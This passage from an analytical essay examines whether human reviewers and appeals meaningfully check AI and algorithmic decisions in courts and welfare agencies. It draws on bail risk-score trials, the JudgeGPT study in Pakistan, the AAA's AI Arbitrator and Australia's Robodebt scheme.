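Huq's Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* applies the same idea to appeals. Individual appeals can increase the number of errors if the wrong people use them. Suppose software grades 1,000 students and gets 50 grades wrong. Ten of those students appeal, and human reviewers correct their grades. But 100 wealthy parents also appeal their children's low grades, which were correct, and the reviewers wrongly raise 30 of them. There are now 70 wrong grades instead of 50. Huq therefore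 wants reviewers to look at how well the whole system performs and how to improve it.

This is a good answer to people who want a human because they assume a human will make fewer mistakes, but a weaker answer to Marit. If the software decides 99% of claims correctly, she may have received the well-calibrated decision that Huq thinks she is owed and still have been wrongly denied the money. Huq could reply that case workers would have wrongly refused other people, who matter as much as she does. But Marit is only asking for someone to look at her payslip, and an agency can do that while also improving the software.

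Huq's proposal also does not answer part of the role-reversal argument, because even a perfectly calibrated machine cannot change places with a defendant. A lower error rate will not satisfy people who think that only equals may judge each other, though those who reject that view will ask why defendants should accept more errors to uphold it.

### The price of waiting for a human

People who insist on a human judge may have to wait a long time for one, as the Crown Court's backlog shows. Suppose a tribunal takes two years to give asylum seekers a human hearing, while an equally accurate AI could decide their claims in a week. A refugee with a valid claim spends two years fearing deportation, perhaps without permission to work, and gets the same answer. If the human hearing exists to protect her dignity, she might reasonably ask to waive the hearing.

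The tribunal could offer everyone a quick AI decision, followed by a fresh human hearing for anyone who wants one. Applicants the AI accepted would have no reason to ask for one. If a fifth of all applicants did ask, the same judges could hear them in about five months instead of the current two years, as long as hearings took no longer than before.

The right to a human hearing would work less well if a human had to decide before the AI's decision took effect. People who needed money or safety quickly would choose the AI and leave the judges to those who could wait, so a right meant for everyone could end up serving mainly people who are financially secure. Governments also influence how long the wait is, and a ministry that has spent too little on judges for years shouldn't be able to cite the resulting delays as proof that human hearings are impractical.

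Cheaper AI judges might also let more people take disputes to a public court, including some who now have to use private arbitration, as Chen and colleagues point out. Without an AI judge, these people may have to accept an arbitrator required by a company's contract or give up their claim.

### How fair do people think AI judges are?

Chen and colleagues tested how ordinary Americans react to AI judges. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 people a story about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version, but a human made the decision in some and an algorithm in others. The story described both as highly competent.

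John had a hearing in about half of the versions. When the decision-maker was an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. In some versions the decision was easy to retrace with a flowchart, and in the others it was too complex to describe simply. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

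| Change in the story | Effect on rating, three kinds of case (2020) | Effect on rating, bail only (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is easy to understand | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the bail experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised the fairness rating by about as much as replacing the human with an algorithm lowered it. An algorithm that offered both therefore seemed about as fair as a human who offered neither. But these features improved the ratings of human judges too, so people still rated the human as fairer when everything else was equal. When John had a hearing, human judges averaged about 4.9 and the algorithm 4.3.

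Comparing a good AI procedure with a poor human one can still make sense. If Marit's alternative is a case worker who reads her file and sends a form letter, an AI that listens to her and explains its decision might seem just as fair. The comparison would be misleading for a criminal trial, where the defendant already gets a hearing.

Participants' other answers suggest that they mainly doubted the quality of the algorithm's work. Beliefs about its accuracy explained about 29% of the gap in ratings, and beliefs about its thoroughness explained 27%. Beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective explained 12%, and beliefs about whether he felt he had a good chance to speak explained only 2%. Much of the gap might disappear if people came to believe that AI judges were accurate. These percentages depend on a statistical assumption that the researchers could not verify, and they leave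 about 30% of the gap unexplained, some of which could be an objection of principle.

In the 2020 experiment, the researchers found no clear evidence that people minded an algorithm more when it passed a prison sentence than when it refused a refund. This seems to count against the idea that a human matters most where there is blame to assign, but the experiment was too small to rule out a considerably larger gap for sentencing. Participants were also reading about a stranger, and someone waiting to hear whether he will go to prison might care more about who decides.

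Later studies found the same gap and other ways to narrow it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, asked people to rate the fairness of government decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. People rated fully automated decisions lowest and machine predictions with a lot of human involvement highest. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, tested the effect of giving reasons in a study of 4,250 people. Reasons raised the fairness ratings of both humans and machines, but reasons tailored to the individual helped machines more and closed most of the gap.

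These ratings cannot show that a procedure is fair. Chen and colleagues warn that a state could hold long hearings that never change a result, or give soothing but untrue explanations. But perceptions matter, since people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. Perceptions also bear on Winter's argument, which starts from the possibility that AI courts would lose legitimacy. If a hearing and tailored reasons are enough to keep public trust, legislators will have less excuse to take power from the courts.

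### When a human only signs

A government could try to answer all these objections by having a human sign each decision. A case worker who approved 300 of the software's refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day would have 90 seconds for each, enough to read the name and the proposed result but not to find a missing payslip.

| Argument | What would satisfy it | Is a quick signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
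| Role reversal | A human who decides the case, ideally a citizen drawn by lot | No. The signer could be judged in turn but has not judged anyone |
| Dignity | A human judge for criminal convictions, and a human hearing or appeal on request for other claims | No. Nobody has listened |
| Answerability | A person or institution that can explain and correct the decision | Only in form. The signer can take the blame but cannot explain the result |
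| Independence | Many people able to refuse, or divided control over the model | Only if signers would notice a change and stop signing |

A case worker's signature comes closest to satisfying the argument about answerability, but it may also do harm. If the software wrongly refuses Marit, the agency can blame the case worker who signed, even though they had no real chance to catch the error. The officials who chose the software and set the quota of 300 may then escape blame.

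The public seems much easier to satisfy. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Some decisions came from a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Overall, participants thought these decisions were as fair as those made by a human alone, even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation.

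The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. In an earlier version of the study, which ACLE (2025), a research centre in Amsterdam, summarised for a seminar, Black participants saw a smaller difference between human and AI courts to begin with. Neither summary explains why, but people who distrust human judges may be less reassured when one of them signs the decision.

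The researchers call the danger "human-washing", meaning that a token human makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. A government that cared only about public acceptance could save money by giving its reviewers as little time as possible. Because the experiments varied how closely the human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, a belief that the judge had studied the case can't by itself explain why participants approved of a minimal review. They may have thought that even a brief look by a human would catch the worst mistakes.

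## Does a person who reviews an AI's advice or draft really check it?

Judges who get advice from software often overrule it, so most of them don't approve it automatically. But in the best field studies, combining a judge with software rarely produced better decisions, and in one city the judges' changes led to worse results than following the software's advice would have. There is much less evidence on people who review a complete draft, which is easier to approve without thinking than a bare score.

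### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without testing it enough. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes two kinds of error it causes. People make an omission error when they fail to act because the system gave no warning, and a commission error when they follow its advice despite contrary evidence. A case worker makes an omission error by signing Marit's refusal because the software didn't flag a missing month of pay, and a commission error by trusting the software's figure over the payslip in Marit's file.

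Experts are prone to this bias too, and training reduces it but doesn't remove it. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers thought the system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) defines as the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong. A case worker who remembers one terrible mistake by the software may start rejecting its sound drafts too.

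An agency can't prove that its reviewers are paying attention by citing its override rate, the share of drafts they reject. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and rejecting a draft reverses its outcome. A reviewer with an override rate of 5% could be rejecting 50 drafts at random without reading any. On average, this reviewer would catch 2.5 errors and reverse 47.5 sound drafts, leaving the agency with 95 wrong decisions instead of 50. A careful reviewer with the same override rate might catch 45 errors and wrongly reject five sound drafts, leaving only ten wrong decisions.

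A low rate of changes is equally weak evidence of whether reviewers check the drafts. They may rarely change anything because the software is excellent or because they never open the file. To tell which, somebody has to find out which drafts were wrong.

### Bail in Dane County

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran what *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) calls the first randomised field trial of how risk scores affect judges. Judges there decide whether a newly arrested person must deposit money to go free (cash bail) or can just promise to return. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

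*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data from the trial, which gave the judge the software's recommendation in a random half of cases. The software calculated a recommendation in every case, so the researchers could also see how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had not seen. The percentages below come from the paper's counts for 1,891 cases.

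| | Judge had not seen the advice | Judge had seen the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the software advised it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge required no deposit when the software advised none | 85.1% | 88.6% |

Seeing the software's advice raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. The judge agreed with the software in three out of four cases after seeing its advice (right-hand column), but would have reached the same result in most of those cases without it.

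It is harder to tell whether the advice made decisions more accurate, because nobody knows how people who had to pay a bail deposit would have behaved if released without one. Random assignment solves this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the judge releases 750 in each without a deposit. Of those 750, 150 miss court in the group without advice and 140 in the group with it. Because the groups were divided at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released without a deposit. With advice, the judge must therefore have required deposits from ten more of these people and ten fewer reliable ones. That would be 20 fewer mistakes, although nobody can identify the people involved.

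In the real trial, though, the judge made about as many mistakes with the advice as without it, and showed no sign of being good at spotting which recommendations to reject.

The software alone would have done worse than the judge. In the cases where the judge didn't see its advice, the software recommended cash bail about 36% of the time, and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Many of the extra people the software would have subjected to cash bail would have behaved well without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, although it was a model from 2024 or earlier.

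This result doesn't necessarily contradict the New York bail study, in which an algorithm outperformed judges. The New York researchers compared the two at equal rates of jailing, while the Dane County tool was harsher than the judge. Only about 5% of the people in the trial were later accused of a new violent crime, so a tool that recommends bail for over a third of them is bound to produce many false alarms. A judge may be right to mostly ignore such a tool. The trial is therefore better evidence that mediocre advice doesn't help judges than that judges can't use good advice.

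### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges in Virginia sometimes overruled risk-scoring software because they cared about things it didn't measure. In the early 2000s the state began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. If a score fell below a cutoff, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative punishment.

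Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the risk-score cutoff, for whom the software recommended diversion from incarceration, with people just above it, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The advice therefore influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the software recommended it. Across all nonviolent offenders, the share locked up did not fall, and there was no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

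Age explained much of why judges overrode the recommendations. Young people reoffend more, so they get high risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of being locked up would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It actually rose by 4. The judges may have understood the risk and still thought that a 19-year-old deserved another chance, though someone who cares only about preventing crime would call these overrides errors.

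Other overrides are harder to defend. Virginia's judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for release more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The state had introduced the tool as a bail reform, but racial gaps in release grew.

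Judges may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. For sex offenders, Virginia's tool could only recommend longer maximum sentences, yet sentences fell on average after the state adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political cover. Several judges told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. If a person the tool rated low-risk reoffends after release, the judge can put part of the blame on the tool.

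Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations, and found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendation may have changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges. If so, teaching people about automation bias won't be enough to make them check properly. A case worker who approves Marit's claim against the software's advice may have to defend that choice if it proves wrong, while one who agrees with the software can blame it.

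### Who overrides well?

The most direct evidence on overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. These judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, so they are not supposed to overrule the software out of mercy. The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, for example, the comparison was with releasing the 80 whom the algorithm rated safest. The court assigned cases almost at random to judges who differed in leniency, and the economists used this to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

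Ninety percent of judges did worse than the software would have done when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

However, the remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and in similar cases, so an official with only the override records could not have picked them out. They also had similar experience and politics, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

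The better judges seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges became much more likely to jail other defendants whose risk was low.

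According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered only 62 judges, so the top group had about six members, and the description of what made them good is tentative. But the finding that skill varies is useful, because a court that measured its reviewers' results could let the best override the AI freely and require a second opinion for the rest.

Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also show that people can sometimes catch software's mistakes. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined what happened when some of the scores were incorrect, and Green cites it as evidence that staff overrode many of the wrong scores.

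Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review of the research that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with little sign of over-reliance. They think this should ease lawyers' fears about automation bias. That is fair for risk scores, but a judge who receives a finished ruling only has to sign it, while one who reads that a defendant scored four out of six still has to decide what to do and explain the decision.

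### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial of generative AI in courts took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. Judges can ask it to explain a point of law, tidy up their writing, summarise a file or draft an order.

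The economists randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The targeted course taught judges to check the tool's answers against the original sources, through six 90-minute evening lectures with practical exercises.

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Average logins | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT | About 56 | About 212 |
| 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | About 10 | About 25 |
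| 182 | No | Technology and law in general | None | None |

The targeted course also led judges to use the tool more for improving text and summarizing, and less for open-ended legal questions, where made-up answers are harder to detect.

Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In a district where about 20% of judges had taken the targeted course, the increase was roughly 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who took the targeted course in spring 2024. They did not compare the three groups for this result, because the court records end in December 2024, before the two smaller groups began their courses. The records therefore can't show whether judges with the tool but no targeted training would have resolved fewer cases.

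The effect also looks surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them resolved over 30% more cases while sending the tool about five prompts a week. That is possible if the prompts replaced hours of drafting. But participation was voluntary, and districts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons, although they looked similar to the other districts beforehand.

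The same 20-point rise in the share of trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a change of less than 1% that may be due to chance. Mehmood and colleagues take the lack of an increase as a sign that greater speed did not reduce quality.

The number of appeals is a weak sign of how many decisions are wrong, because an appeal shows that someone was unhappy and thought the case worth continuing, not that the judge was wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and 10% of the people they harm appeal, along with 15 people who lost fairly, for a total of 20 appeals. If the AI doubles the number of wrong decisions to 100 but explains them so smoothly that only 5% of the people harmed appeal, there are still 20 appeals. The Pakistani figures also cover only appeals to other judges within the same courts, during the first nine months. It may take years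 to learn how many decisions higher courts reverse, and reversals don't include the errors that nobody appeals.

The economists also compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. A GPT model that wasn't told which was which chose the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, against 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers who read a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. So the judgments probably became clearer and better argued. But a reader who sees only the judgment, like Volokh's panel, can't tell whether its facts are right.

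In the chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept, in nearly 60% of prompts. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided and wanted help wording the decision. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. For those prompts, the AI did the judge's work and the judge's role was to review it. The trial measured how much judges used the tool but not how many of its mistakes they caught, so it can't show how well they reviewed its work.

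### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has a more elaborate review process for its AI Arbitrator than the court systems that draft rulings in Taiwan and Abu Dhabi. The association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the launch in November 2025. The arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes in which both sides agree to use it and argue entirely in writing. The association trained it on its own past construction awards, with examples that experts had labelled.

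According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, a case proceeds as follows:

1. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources.
2. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The software writes an overview of the case with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment on it for the arbitrator.
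4. The software prepares summaries of the key issues, which the human arbitrator reviews and edits.
5. The software analyses those issues, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
6. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, makes any changes and issues the final version.

The parties' check in steps 2 and 3 is the best part of the design. A builder who knows that the owner approved an extra wall will notice if the summary leaves out the email that proves it, while an arbitrator who reads only the summary would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. In a benefit case, the same step would let Marit see that the software had counted 141,000 kroner and send in her payslip before anyone refused her.

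But the parties never see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the software has the email but gets its legal effect wrong, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is final. That is a serious limitation, because American courts rarely reopen an arbitration award just because the arbitrator erred on the merits.

By the time the draft award arrives, the arbitrator has already read the software's summaries, list of issues and analysis. The published steps do not require the arbitrator to write down a provisional decision first. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators could become reviewers of the software's output instead of independent decision-makers.

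The American Arbitration Association's website says that "only the human arbitrator decides the case". Its slides for a February presentation, *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), put more emphasis on the AI, saying that it "performs structured legal reasoning" and drafts decisions, which the arbitrator "edits if necessary". Both descriptions can be true, but an arbitrator who edits a draft only if necessary may do much less than one who decides a case from the beginning.

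The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. Its launch statement, FAQ and February slides contain no comparable figure for arbitrators' changes to the drafts. The slides mention "ongoing review through human edits", so the association apparently tracks these changes. Publishing the share of drafts that arbitrators change would be a start, provided the association separated minor corrections from changes to who wins.

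Even then, the figure would be as ambiguous as any override rate. If arbitrators changed the outcome in 4% of cases, the software might be very good or the arbitrators might be inattentive. The association could learn more by giving some arbitrators only the original documents from finished cases and comparing their awards with those that reviewers had approved. It has already tested the software against completed cases, so it should have suitable material.

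### Can a weak check be worse than none?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official materials on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that if the review doesn't work, requiring it can do harm, because officials and the public may accept a flawed system that they would have rejected without human review. Wisconsin's highest court, for instance, allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing partly because they could overrule it.

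Such rules can also shift blame to front-line staff, as happened in Detroit after police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology and the police chief both blamed the investigators. The investigators had done poor work, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief admitted was wrong about 96% of the time.

Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that people can supervise it as planned, and then to get approval through a public process. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, Green would rely mostly on the algorithm, because too much human interference might make the results worse. Marit's earnings test could qualify if the income register was accurate.

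Green, following earlier research, also calls it an irony of automation that agencies adopt software because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. This argument is strong when the reviewer and the software look at the same information, but weaker when the reviewer can find facts the software lacks, for example by telephoning Marit's employer. Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is true of most judges in the bail study, but not of the top 10%, who are worth learning from.

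In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that adding a person to an automated system often fails to combine the strengths of both. But they think lawmakers go wrong by requiring a human without specifying what the human is for. The person may be there to correct errors, to treat the people affected with dignity, to take responsibility, or to slow things down. Each role requires a different person with different powers.

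A person who corrects errors needs Marit's payslips and time to add them up. A person who gives her a hearing needs patience and the power to act on what she says, and may be valuable to her even if the error rate stays the same. A person who takes responsibility needs control over how the agency sets up the software, which a case worker doesn't have. If the law requires only that a human approve the refusal, the agency can hire someone who does none of these things.

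The Dane County study tested whether advice made bail decisions more accurate, but not whether defendants felt that someone had listened to them or whether anyone answered for mistakes. A government that requires human review for those reasons can't justify it by promising fewer errors, but a study that finds no effect on accuracy doesn't refute its case either.

### What a real review needs

A person whose job is to correct errors needs enough time, independent information and the authority to disagree, and needs to form a view before seeing the draft.

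Review time is the easiest thing to measure and the first thing a busy agency will cut. If it takes 15 minutes to read a claim and check the pay records, a case worker can review about 30 claims a day, not 300. To keep the workload that low, the agency could let the software approve straightforward claims and send reviewers only the refusals, but it would still need to audit some approvals.

Information from outside the software matters most, so the reviewer should have the original documents and be able to contact the claimant. But more information is not always better, as shown by the bail judges who gave weight to race and out-of-state addresses. An agency should find out which extra facts improve decisions and teach reviewers to look for them.

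Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the AI without facing extra work or a penalty. Green notes that some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override. This may discourage careless changes, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. An agency could ask for one or two sentences of explanation whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the draft, and judge reviewers by how often they are right instead of how often they agree.

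Reviewers should form a view before they see the software's answer. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that seeing even one bad answer can anchor a person's thinking. They cite an experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced judges' sentences at least as much as precedent did. Green is sceptical of most remedies but considers having people make a preliminary decision promising.

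Suppose software is right in 95% of 1,000 claims, and a reviewer who hasn't seen its drafts is right in 90%, independently of the software. They will disagree on about 140 claims, including 45 of the software's 50 errors. If the reviewer's answer always prevailed, the agency would make 100 errors, twice as many as the software alone. If a third person who is also right 90% of the time, independently of the others, decided the disputed claims, about 19 errors would remain, 14 among those claims and five that the software and the reviewer both got wrong. Real disputed claims are probably harder than average, so the gain would be smaller.

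This process needs a full human decision on every claim, so it would cancel much of the saving from automation. An agency might use it only for refusals or for a random tenth of all claims. The order of work matters too. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome first and then used a language model to write the justification. The judges did form their own view, but the model's output only supported that view, so it could not alert them to a mistake. To get a useful second opinion, the court would have to generate the draft without giving the software the judge's view, and keep the draft sealed until the judge has recorded a decision.

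An agency can test its reviewers by mixing drafts with known errors into their normal work and withdrawing those drafts before they reach a claimant. If it plants 50 bad drafts, the reviewer who rejects one draft in 20 at random will find two or three. The careful reviewer from the earlier example, who also rejects one in 20 in normal work, will find about 45.

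## Do appeals catch the errors of automated decisions?

Appeals correct mistakes for some of the people who appeal, who are usually a small share of those harmed. They can also reveal a fault that affects thousands of others, but that helps only if someone with the power to fix it takes notice. In March 2017 an Australian tribunal explained why an automated debt scheme was unlawful, but the government kept using it until November 2019.

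### What an appeal needs

To start an appeal, Marit must receive the refusal, suspect that it is wrong, find out where to complain and do so before the deadline. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) calls the effort and stress of dealing with a government programme "administrative burden" and notes that it tends to weigh most on people with the fewest resources. Appeals are therefore often least likely to come from the people most likely to need a benefit.

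The law also often allows appeals only against final decisions. Marit can appeal if the software refuses her claim, but she may have nothing to appeal against if it puts her in a queue for further checks, even if those checks take a year.

The reviewer then needs a record of what the first decision-maker knew, and Marit needs reasons, because she can't dispute a calculation she has never seen. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a case in West Virginia, where a contractor's algorithm cut the public health funding of a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. A federal court ruled in her favour. The contractor had not disclosed which factors the algorithm used or explained her result, and the court thought this created an unacceptable risk of arbitrary mistakes.

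Finally, the reviewer must be free to disagree. That depends partly on who employs the reviewer and partly on the standard of review.

### How much weight should the first decision get?

Australia's federal tribunal reviews cases afresh, acting in place of the original official to reach the "correct or preferable" decision. Even so, it normally applies lawful government policy unless there are strong reasons not to in the particular case.

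American courts defer to agencies more on questions of fact than on questions of law. When a federal judge reviews a refusal of disability benefits, the agency's findings stand if "substantial evidence" supports them. The Supreme Court defines this as "more than a mere scintilla", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, and says the threshold is not high. A judge who would have approved the claim may therefore have to uphold the refusal. On questions of law, the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright* (2024) to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of it.

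Appeal courts usually defer to the original decision because the first judge saw the witnesses, or because the agency knows the subject better. The first reason largely disappears when an AI adjudicator worked from a file, since it had only the evidence that the reviewer can read. The second may get stronger, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the software and only redoes its work will reverse many correct decisions.

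Fresh review therefore makes most sense when the reviewer can get information the software didn't have, for example from Marit's payslip. It also prevents an agency that chose the software and wrote its instructions from asking a court to trust the result.

Katyal draws another reason for close review from American constitutional law. American courts generally trust elected legislators but look harder at laws that burden minorities, because the majority may neglect people with little political power. Katyal argues that AI carries a similar risk. A system may treat members of a group badly, without anyone intending it, if the group barely appears in its training data or appears mainly as a target of past discrimination.

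### Who appeals, and who wins?

British benefit claimants who reach a tribunal hearing win more often than they lose. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the tribunals closed 31,000 social security and child support appeals between April and June 2026. They decided 65% of these at a hearing, and 60% of those hearings, about 12,000, ended with a better result for the claimant.

Few people on benefits appeal. Most appeals concern the Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. In April 2026, 4 million people in England and Wales were entitled to it, according to *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). In recent years, fewer than one in ten PIP decisions has gone to a tribunal. Claimants must first ask the department to reconsider, and some give up when it refuses again.

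Those who continue have to wait around eight months, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026), which also reports well over 100,000 outstanding appeals. Open cases rose by 63% in the year to June.

A success rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of all benefit decisions are wrong, because people with weak cases have less reason to appeal and claimants often bring evidence that the first official never saw. In Northern Ireland in 2025–26, 58.2% of appellants won at oral hearings, against 25.2% of those whose appeals the tribunal decided on paper. Law Centre NI's *Social security appeal statistics 2025-26* suggests that tribunals learn more by questioning people. Some of the gap may exist because people with stronger cases ask for hearings. But if even half of it comes from the questioning, an appeal decided only on the file would miss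 many errors.

### A hypothetical agency

Suppose an agency's automated system wrongly refuses payments to 30,000 people a year. If 5% of them (1,500 people) appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 1,200 errors, or 4%. The other 28,800 people go without their money. A better tribunal would barely help, because even if all 1,500 won, appeals would correct only 5% of the errors.

People whom the agency was right to refuse can appeal too. If there are 200,000 of them, 1% appeal, and a tenth of those appeals succeed by mistake, the tribunal hears 3,500 appeals in all and allows 1,400, or 40%. Only 13% of the refusals were wrong, so the agency could not have worked out its error rate from the tribunal's results. The tribunal has also made 200 new errors, which reduces its net gain to 1,000 corrections.

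An audit can find errors even if nobody complains. Suppose that a single fault, such as a failure to handle late pay reports, causes 5,000 of the wrong refusals, or 0.5% of all decisions. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen decisions would include five affected cases on average, and would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one (the chance of including none is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%).

The auditors still have to recognise the error. If they notice it in 60% of affected files, their chance of finding it at least once falls to 95%. If they check every decision against the same incomplete income register, they will not find it.

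Appeals are better than this audit at catching rare faults. Suppose another fault affects one decision in 10,000, or 100 people a year, and people harmed by either fault appeal at the usual rate of 5%.

| Share of decisions with the fault | People harmed | Chance that at least one appeals | Chance that an audit of 1,000 includes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.3% |
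| 0.01% | 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |

Appeals correct few errors directly, but they can expose errors for the agency to fix. The agency's response to losing an appeal therefore matters more than how many appeals it loses. If one successful appeal over a late pay report led the agency to reopen all 5,000 similar refusals, that would correct over four times as many errors as the 1,200 individual successful appeals.

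The table assumes that people harmed by a fault are as likely to appeal as anyone else. If the fault is that the agency sends letters to old addresses, perhaps none of those harmed will appeal.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, searched for people who had been overpaid benefits. Those benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods. The software divided each figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

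A student might claim benefit from July to December, while she has no income, and then earn $26,000 from January to June. The Robodebt software would spread her pay over all 26 fortnights of the financial year and calculate that she earned $1,000 in each. It would treat her truthful reports of zero income as false and produce a debt. She would have to pay unless she could find payslips that might be several years old. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, noticed the mistake in 2017 and recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

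Before Robodebt, staff checked such discrepancies by hand and raised about 20,000 debts a year. The automated scheme could raise that many in a week. It produced 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, later learned that several people with alleged debts had died by suicide.

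Carney estimates that one in 2,000 of the debts reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. People first had to go through up to two internal reviews. The department also avoided issuing the formal decisions they needed to go to the tribunal, so they had to keep arguing with the department or give up.

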